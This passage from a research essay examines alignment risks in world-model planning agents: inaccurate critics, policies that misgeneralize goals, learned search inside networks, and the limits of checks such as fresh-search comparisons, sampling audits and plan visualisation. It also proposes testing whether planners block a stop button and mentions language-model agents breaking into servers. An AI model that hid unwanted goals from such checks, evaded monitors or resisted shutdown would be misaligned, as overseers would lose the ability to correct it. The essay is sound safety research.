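It plans only three steps ahead. If each step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the whole future is worth 100, with 2.97 coming from the three planned steps and 97.03 from the critic's estimate of the rest. Earning 10% more reward in each planned step adds 0.30 to a plan's score, while a 1% overestimate by the critic adds 0.97. If the designers changed the reward but kept the old critic, about 97% of the score would still be based on the old goal.

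Measured errors are much larger than 1%. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's estimates with the rewards TD-MPC2's policy earned over 100 episodes. The critic overestimated by 15% on a simple balancing task with 4 numbers per action, by 231% on a simulated dog with 36, and by 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks with 61.

If a critic overrates every state by the same amount, even a large error leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Only uneven errors can change which plan the agent chooses. Lin and colleagues found that planning reduces the agent's sensitivity to the critic's errors by a factor of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$. With a discount rate of 0.99 and a horizon of three, that guarantees a reduction of only about 2%.

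They argue that these errors persist because of a mismatch between planner and policy. The planner chooses the actions that the critic learns from, but the critic estimates how well the policy would do. In their toy example, an agent that plans one step ahead can finish in a place with a reward of 10 or in a worse place that the critic overrates. When it starts on the left, it sees the reward of 10 and always takes it, so it never visits the overrated place or corrects the estimate. When it starts on the right, it goes to the overrated place. An agent that followed the critic would have gone there early and discovered the mistake. Good planning during training can therefore hide a critic's errors until the agent starts somewhere unfamiliar.

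*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also points out that if the policy is much weaker than the planner, the critic estimates the value of a future in which the policy takes over. A plan could then get a low score because it ends in a position that the planner could handle but the policy could not.

The repairs work unevenly. Lin and colleagues changed fewer than ten lines of code to keep the policy close to the planner's recorded actions. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) makes three more changes to that system. The critic learns from several observed rewards at a time, the planner subtracts a penalty when an ensemble of critics disagrees about the value of a plan's final state, and the policy copies the planner's actions more closely when they came from successful episodes. The table gives average returns on four humanoid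 tasks.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | Lin and colleagues | Boyalakuntla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 196 | 852 | 658 |
| Sitting down (hard) | 744 | 821 | 635 |
| Clearing hurdles | 86 | 199 | 466 |
| Balancing (hard) | 102 | 98 | 387 |

The results vary greatly between training runs. The score of 387 has a standard deviation of 255, and all three systems fall short of the benchmark's target of 800 on that task. Boyalakuntla and colleagues also acknowledge that the disagreement penalty is limited because disagreement is only a stand-in for error. Critics that learned from the same recordings can agree and all be wrong.

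These studies found inaccurate critics, but none that pursue a different goal. A critic does no searching, so it can't have an inner objective in Hubinger's sense. The planner does the searching, and an uneven error in the critic then works much like an unwanted term in the objective. Byrnes feared this would happen with plans unlike anything the agent has tried.

### A policy that proposes or replaces the plan

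In TD-MPC2, the policy alone does much worse than the planner. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports average scores of 367 for the policy against 657 for the full system on one set of control tasks, 224 against 761 on humanoid tasks, and 0.38 against 0.67 on robot-arm tasks. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that the gap depends on task difficulty. The policy nearly matched the planner on a simple walking robot but hardly improved on a running humanoid and a running dog, where the planner did well.

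*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) explains that the planner and policy drift apart because the critic learns from the states and actions the planner explores, while the policy is adjusted towards whichever nearby action the critic rates highest. Unless something links them, they are unlikely to settle on the same behavior. *Fast World Planner* (2026) describes several successors that link them, including BMPC, by Wang, Guo and colleagues, whose policy imitates the planner directly. Imitation largely closes the gap. In Spieler and Behnke's tests of BMPC on six tasks with camera images, the policy alone did at least as well as the planner on three, and its largest shortfall was 625 against the planner's 709.

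A weak policy can matter even when the planner makes the final choice, because the policy often proposes the plans. On the running humanoid, Spieler and Behnke's planner scored 531 when it refined a handful of the policy's proposals, while the policy alone scored 458. When they replaced the proposals with 512 random plans and allowed five times as many improvement steps, the score fell to 7. The search found good plans only near those the policy had proposed.

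All these gaps measure how well the policy does its task, and a policy with a low score may simply lack skill. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which their agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often dodged the obstacles expertly, ran past the coin and went to the end of the level. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this less common.

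Copying a planner can produce the same failure. Suppose the warehouse robot drives along an aisle with positions 0 to 10, starting at 5. Shelf A is at 10 and shelf B is at 0. The cost is the distance from the goal shelf after five steps. The engineers train a policy to copy the planner while the goal is shelf A, so the planner always drives right. The policy receives the goal image along with the camera image, but "drive to the goal shelf" and "drive right" lead to identical actions in every recording, and more recordings of the same kind can't separate them. Suppose the policy learns to drive right, and an operator then changes the goal to shelf B.

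| How the robot uses the policy | Where it ends | Cost of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: the planner searches from scratch | 0 | 0 |
| Search starts from the policy's plan, penalty of 1 per changed step | 0 | 0 |
| Search starts from the policy's plan, penalty of 3 per changed step | 10 | 10 |
| Planner takes the best of 512 plans drawn from the policy | Usually 4 or 6 | 4 or 6 |
| Policy acts alone | 10 | 10 |

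Changing one step from right to left brings the robot two positions closer to shelf B, so the planner makes the change if the penalty is below 2. In the fourth row, the policy drives right with probability 95% at each step. A plan with five steps to the left is so rare under this policy that the best of 512 plans usually has only two or three.

Liu and colleagues penalize departures from the policy's plan to keep the search out of regions where the world model is wrong. But the same penalty gives a misgeneralized policy more influence over the result. The written cost changed correctly in every row of the table, but in three of the five rows the robot still did not reach the shelf.

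Engineers can repair the policy by replanning from stored situations under the new cost. Wang, Guo and colleagues already refresh their policy's examples in a similar way, but to save computation they replan only 0.8% of the samples at a time, compared with about 99% in earlier methods. After a change of goal, a policy trained this way would keep learning from old plans for a while.

### Networks that learn to plan

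Hubinger's first assumption, that training can produce a search procedure, was mostly speculation in 2019. The best evidence now comes from games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from 250 million moves, without a world model or a hand-coded search procedure.

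They first trained linear probes, which are small classifiers, to read the network's internal activity and predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. These probes did far better than others that received only the board. Next, they gave the agent extra computation by making it stand still for five steps before its first move, and the plan that the probes read out improved. Finally, they edited the activity to insert a different plan in levels with a short route and a long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials when the edits targeted its own path and 80.6% when they targeted a box's path. Random edits of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

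In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of its channels, which are groups of numbers, directly record where a box or the agent will move. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that store plans cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. The weights between the plan channels extend a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They also encode how each move changes a position, so the network had learned part of a world model. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40-square level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

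The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is closer to an agent with an amortized policy. Its policy network learns to reproduce the results of a tree search, much as LeCun's Mode-1 policy learns from the planner. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network represents future moves in some positions, even when it plays without the search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked whether the network always uses these representations. They worked out which move it would choose after each of its 15 layers, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the right move after a middle layer but played a different one after the last.

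The network was still looking ahead in the puzzles it failed. A probe could read the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles it solved. But the last layers favored safe, quiet moves, while most of the solutions required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from activity associated with the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

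This is the clearest measured example of condition 6 failing inside a single network, since a learned habit overrode the result of a learned search. It is much weaker evidence for a hidden goal. Sokoban agents plan routes to the targets, as they were trained to do, and Leela still played to win even though its habit made it play worse. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Still, a policy designed without a planner may contain a search after training, and nobody wrote down what that search would aim for.

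### Errors that a policy inherits from its world model

A world model can bias the choice of plans without searching or having a goal of its own. A planner may exploit the model's prediction errors, but information missing from the model can matter as much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that a model that predicts rewards may represent two situations identically even when they differ in something needed to act safely. Suppose the warehouse robot earns rewards for fast deliveries, and a wet floor has never slowed it down. Its latent state may then be the same for wet and dry floors. If so, the planner would choose the same speed on both, putting anyone walking there at greater risk on the wet one.

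Model errors have a longer-lasting effect when a policy trains inside the model, as in Dreamer 4, because the errors pass into the policy and the critic (survey *Physical AI*, 2026). Correcting the model changes a planner's next decision but does not change a policy that has already been trained.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, analyzes which errors matter. It proves that random errors in the reward leave the average direction of training unchanged, and that more imagined runs reduce the remaining noise. More runs do not remove a systematic bias. Suppose a route past the packing tables is really worth 0.50 and a clear route 0.52, but the learned reward model overrates the first route by 0.05, at 0.55. If random errors have a typical size of 0.2, averaging over 10,000 imagined trips shrinks their average to about 0.002. The bias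 is still 0.05, so the robot learns to drive past the people at the tables.

Timor and colleagues also bound the total loss. A reward error at each step adds at most that error times $1/(1-\gamma)$, a factor of 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Their full bound, which also covers errors in predicted movement, held in all 525 small simulated cases they tried, but the actual loss was typically about 65 times smaller than the bound.

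The errors also occur in different states as the policy improves. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) observes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states a changed policy visits. For this reason, World-VLA-Loop, one system it describes, feeds the updated policy's experience back into the model.

### Comparing the policy with a fresh search

Engineers can check a modular agent's policy in any situation by running the planner from scratch under the current cost and comparing the two plans, which has no equivalent for a language model. Wang, Guo and colleagues did something similar when they measured how far the predicted value of the planner's final plan exceeded the average for the policy's proposals. The gap kept growing for the running humanoid and the dog but stayed small for the walking robot.

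Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles that the network had overridden. The search spent an average of 93.1% of its effort on the correct move and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. A comparison with a fresh search would have caught almost all of these failures.

In the aisle, the check finds no problem when the goal is shelf A, because the policy and the planner both drive right. When the goal is shelf B, the policy's plan has a cost of 10 and the planner's has a cost of 0. The engineers therefore have to test situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions. A goal-image planner makes this fairly easy, since they can try thousands of goals in the world model without moving the robot. But they still have to think of the right goals, because the policy passes if every test goal lies to the right.

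The check can also fail because the fresh search usually shares its world model, encoder and critic with the policy's training, so it repeats their errors. If the kitchen robot's harm score doesn't account for the toddler, the planner and the policy will both leave the soup at the edge of the table, and the comparison will show perfect agreement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues make the same point about world models used as judges, whose evidence is weaker the less independent they are from the system they evaluate.

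Disagreement between the search and the policy can mislead too. The search may find a plan with a lower predicted cost only by exploiting errors in the world model, in which case the policy was right. Results can also vary between searches. Liu and colleagues ran one planner three times on the same 50 maze tasks with the same world model, changing only the random starting plans, and it solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them. The outcome changed between runs on 48% of the tasks. Engineers would have to repeat the search several times, and preferably execute both plans in an independent simulator, before concluding that the policy is at fault.

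Limited resources restrict how often a fast policy's decisions can be checked. Suppose a policy acts once a second and makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 decisions, or 3.6 times an hour. Checking a random 1% of its decisions would catch one mistake about every 28 hours, after roughly 100 mistakes. Checks triggered by a new goal or an unfamiliar scene would do better, provided that unfamiliar scenes can be detected reliably.

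Engineers could also read the policy's plan directly, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. But the plan doesn't always predict the action: in Leela, the middle layers often held the correct plan while the network played a different move. Checking every action against a fresh search before the robot moves would keep it from acting on a goal that exists only in the policy. However, the robot would then be as slow as its planner, and the policy was trained to avoid that delay.

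## How much alignment research to devote to planning agents

Objective-driven agents still work mostly in simulated rooms and mazes, while agents built on language models broke into a real company's servers in July 2026. How researchers should divide their time between the two depends on how likely planning agents are to prevail, how much language-model research would still be useful if they did, and how quickly researchers could catch up on planning agents.

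### Money and results

LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris. In March 2026, the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Bezos Expeditions, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

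AMI Labs says on its website that it aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". Its world models are meant to let agents predict the results of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails", an approach that closely follows LeCun's 2022 design. The company lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses.

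So far AMI has produced research. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would not release a product in three months, as an ordinary startup might. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) reported that LeBrun expected the first usable results in about a year. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that AMI had about a dozen staff and no product.

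The company's researchers have since helped to build the hierarchical planner H-JEPA. According to French Tech Journal (2026), the paper and code were released on October 5. The forecaster FutureSearch counts 93 checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) in the release, but does not regard it as a product. Zhang and colleagues also trained H-JEPA on varied recordings of real robots, but tested the resulting plans offline, without moving a robot.

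Other companies that build world models have also raised money, including Luma, General Intuition and Runway (The Deep View), World Labs (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*) and Odyssey (Inc. Russia).

| Company | Recent round | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Predicting the results of actions, for planning |
| World Labs | $1 billion | Generating and simulating 3D scenes |
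| Luma | $900 million | Video and multimodal reasoning |
| General Intuition | $320 million | Models for settings that need spatial and temporal reasoning |
| Runway | $315 million | Video models as a route to world models |
| Odyssey | $310 million | Interactive scenes generated from text |

The funding rounds in the table total about $3.9 billion. Just over a quarter went to AMI, the only company listed whose stated plan is to build an objective-driven agent. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates images, video and 3D scenes, with robot planning as one possible use. Odyssey connects its world model to a separate controller that turns predictions into commands. The company says that a controller trained on about two hours of recordings from one video game could play another without further training. Such a controller is closer to a learned policy than to a planner that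 searches for the plan that best meets an objective.

PAN 2, an open model from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, is an exception not listed in the table. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes its purpose as letting people and agents see what an action would lead to before they take it. Olson's *ChatGPT and Claude?* (2026) notes that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent also released world models within two weeks in April. LeBrun himself predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding, so the label is weak evidence about what a company is building.

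LeCun's forecasts are bolder than the results. Tech Brew (2025) quotes him as expecting world models to be the dominant AI architecture "within three to five years". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he was more cautious about human-level intelligence in April 2026, saying that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards it. He also said that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that counts on language models reaching human-level intelligence. The $3.9 billion in the table is at most a few percent of that amount.

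Language models have kept improving. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This is a commentator's account, and one result is weak evidence of average performance. A week later, in *AI #197*, thezvi judged that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessors but worse for many practical purposes.

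LeCun could accept all of this, because his complaint is that language models are helpless in the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued at a conference in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Even if they are right, they haven't yet shown that a better picture of the world makes a better agent. The planners have no result comparable to the language models' results in mathematics, and the best H-JEPA still failed about a quarter of its mazes.

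A 10% chance that planning agents displace language models as the main form of advanced AI is therefore a defensible guess. The chance is probably higher for robots alone, since companies may well use planners to control robots and language models for office work.

### Starting early or waiting

Steven Byrnes, who criticized LeCun's intrinsic cost, has made the strongest case for starting early. He studies what he calls brain-like AGI, an agent with a learned world model, a learned critic and built-in drives. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that language models will not scale to superintelligence but another approach will. He expects that approach to seem irrelevant until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so researchers who wait for it to become impressive would have little time to work on aligning it.

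Early work could also change the design while that is still easy. Nobody has yet built LeCun's configurator or his permanent intrinsic cost, so engineers can still choose a planner and a critic that give the agent no reason to protect its goal. That choice becomes expensive once a company has built products around a different design.

Researchers outside AMI may have to do much of this work. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", so AMI seems unlikely to start from their concerns, although it lists safety among its aims. Governments have also neglected the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (2026) concludes that policy "has barely begun to anticipate" what world models mean for national security.

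The case for waiting starts from an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2016 proposed studying "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI built with roughly the methods that already exist. One advantage is that researchers can run experiments on existing methods, but can only speculate about an algorithm that nobody has invented.

World models exist, but their design is unsettled. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) treats LeCun's approach as one of several, and notes that other researchers have tested a probabilistic version only in theory and toy experiments. Detailed findings may not hold if the design changes. Jia and colleagues found that the same planner failed for different reasons on two sets of tasks, so a fix for a current system could be useless for its successor.

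Language models might also make it less harmful to delay research on planner safety. If they can do serious mathematics, they may soon be able to do much of it. But researchers would then have to trust the language models' work, which is a reason to align language models first. Byrnes could reply that the same models would help engineers build planning agents sooner, which shortens the time available.

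### Programs that could serve both

Some researchers are working on safeguards that don't depend on which design prevails. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, proposed to combine three things:

- a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world,
- a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and
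- a verifier that produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

An objective-driven agent already has a world model, and its guardrail costs are a crude safety specification, but it has no verifier. Sampling 9,000 plans shows only that the chosen plan scored best among them. Nayebi's results suggest that proofs about a single plan are easier than proofs about an agent's behavior in general. If the planner pauses before acting, a verifier could check the plan then.

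The proof would still be only as good as the other two parts, so it wouldn't cover any harm that the specification leaves out. With a learned latent state, someone would also have to work out which combinations of several hundred numbers mean that a toddler is near the table.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that doesn't act. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second component that uses the theories to answer questions. Both keep track of their uncertainty, and neither has goals. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

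This could work with either kind of agent, though Zhao and colleagues' mixed results with predictive guardrails are a warning. Scientist AI is also uncomfortably close to the systems LeCun wants, because a world model that accurately predicts the effects of actions is most of what a planner needs. Anyone who could query it freely could build an objective-driven agent by adding a cost function and a search, so the model's safety would depend partly on who controls access.

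### A simple allocation model

A small calculation shows how the disagreements affect the answer. Suppose the field has 100 researchers, with a share $s$ working specifically on planning agents and the rest on language models. Planning agents prevail with probability $p$, and otherwise language models do. If planning agents prevail, each hour of language-model work is worth $t$ hours of planning-agent work, so at $t = 0.05$, 20 hours of the former are worth one hour of the latter. Planning-agent work is worth nothing if language models prevail.

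Assume also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of useful work adds the same benefit. The expected benefit is then

$$V(s) = (1-p)\ln(1-s) + p\,\ln\bigl(s + t(1-s)\bigr)$$

The best share is where moving one more researcher gains as much in one future as it loses in the other:

$$\frac{1-p}{1-s} = \frac{p(1-t)}{s + t(1-s)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s^* = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

If $t$ exceeds $p$, the formula gives a negative number, and the best share is zero.

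With $p = 0.10$ and $t = 0$, ten of the 100 researchers should work on planning agents. With $t = 0.05$, the share falls to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, which is about five researchers. The other 95 together contribute as much to planning agents as nearly five dedicated researchers would, so the useful total is again ten. Whenever $t$ is below $p$, the formula sets the number of dedicated researchers so that this total equals a share $p$ of all researchers.

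| Chance that planning agents prevail | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.05$ | $t = 0.10$ | $t = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 26.3% | 22.2% | 12.5% |

When planning agents are unlikely to prevail, a small change in how much language-model alignment work would carry over to them matters as much as a small change in their chances. For example, someone who gives planning agents a 10% chance should assign ten people to work on them if they expect nothing to carry over, but nobody if they expect a tenth of the language-model work to do so.

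The model leaves out lead time. Suppose that after a shift, researchers could still do dedicated work worth as much as that of five of today's 100 researchers before it was too late. With $p = 0.10$ and $t = 0$, the best share today falls from 10% to 5.5%. If the late work were worth that of 11 or more researchers, the best share today would be zero. Byrnes and people who would rather wait disagree mostly about how much late work will be possible. Byrnes expects almost no time for it, which keeps the share near 10%.

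It also assumes that both futures are equally dangerous. If a failure with planning agents would be three times as bad, the best share with $t = 0.05$ rises from 5.3% to 21%. One could defend a weight of three because the classical arguments fit these agents better. If LeCun is right that guardrails make planners safer, the weight should be below one. At one third, the best share for the same $t$ is zero.

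The assumption that one design wins is probably the least realistic. Something has to turn an operator's request into a cost function, and a language model is an obvious candidate. It would then be the configurator in LeCun's design, and its misunderstandings or unwanted goals would reach the planner through the cost function. Much of the research on language models would apply directly, and $t$ could be far above 0.10.

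The formula gives a share for the whole field, so one researcher's choice depends on how many people already work on planners. If five researchers in 100 should work on planners and only one does, the next person should probably join, even though the other 95 should keep working on other things.

### Which topics transfer

Nobody has measured $t$, and it must vary greatly between topics. These ratings are rough judgments, ordered from the topic that transfers best to the one that transfers least.

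| Topic | Transfer from language models to planning agents |
|---|---|
| Cost specification | High |
| Corrigibility | High for theory, low for training methods |
| Interpretability of latent states | Moderate: methods transfer, findings don't |
| Evaluation of planners | Low |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Close to zero |

Research on cost specification transfers well between language models and planning agents because developers of both train networks to predict human judgments and then optimize against the networks' scores. A language model's network scores its answers during reinforcement learning, while a robot's might score how much harm a plan would do. Researchers working on either system need to know where optimization makes the scores unreliable. A planner optimizes against the scores at every decision, so a method that works during a language model's training may still be too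 weak for a planner.

Corrigibility theory about offsets, uncertainty and incomplete preferences was always meant to apply to any agent with an objective. Hudson tested one idea on both small simulated agents and language models. But the practical remedies differ between language models and planners. Developers might change a language model's instructions or training examples, whereas a planner's designers would change how it scores a future in which someone has given it a new goal.

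Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what a network represents internally, work on both language models and planning agents. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to read the robot's position and posture from each level of H-JEPA. The same technique could show whether a latent state represents the operator's hand or the stop button, which affects whether the agent could plan around them. Simulators also provide ground truth for every frame, which researchers studying a language model's beliefs seldom have. Findings about particular language models would not carry over to planning agents.

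Evaluating planners requires different experiments, such as comparing the world model with a simulator. Robotics researchers already do much of this because they want their planners to work. *Stuck in Place* (2026), which diagnoses planners that stall, cites several other 2026 studies of planning failures. One of them is *ARC-Bench*, and according to its title, replanning can hide a world model's broken ranking of actions. Alignment researchers would add little by repeating such work but could add more by testing for harm. For instance, they could put a simulated operator with a stop button into the block-pushing task, include some shutdowns in the training recordings, and count how often the planner blocks the button as its search gets stronger. The test needs no large model, and researchers could start from the published code for several planners.

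Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, to catch bad intentions early. A latent planner writes no such text, so the nearest equivalent is to turn its predicted states back into pictures and look at the plan, as Zhang and colleagues did to illustrate theirs. But their pictures lose detail, such as the position of the robot's legs, at the higher levels, which plan furthest ahead. A person checking a plan would therefore see the least detail in its longest-range part.

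A world model that predicts pictures directly would be easier for people to monitor, but it is slower. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that planning takes about 16 seconds per action with V-JEPA 2-AC and about four minutes with a planner that generates pixels. Engineers will be tempted to use the faster design, but doing so would give up some oversight.

A researcher can use these differences without settling the argument about $p$. Suppose one topic is worth 0.9 units per researcher for language models and 0.3 for planning agents. If all 100 researchers chose it, the field would have 90 units if the future belongs to language models and 30 if it belongs to planning agents. Splitting the researchers 90 to 10 between two specialized topics, each worth one unit per researcher in its own future and nothing in the other, would give 90 and 10. The shared topic is therefore the better choice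 at any value of $p$ above zero, and cost specification might be such a topic. Dedicated researchers could then concentrate on what it doesn't cover, such as the test with the stop button.
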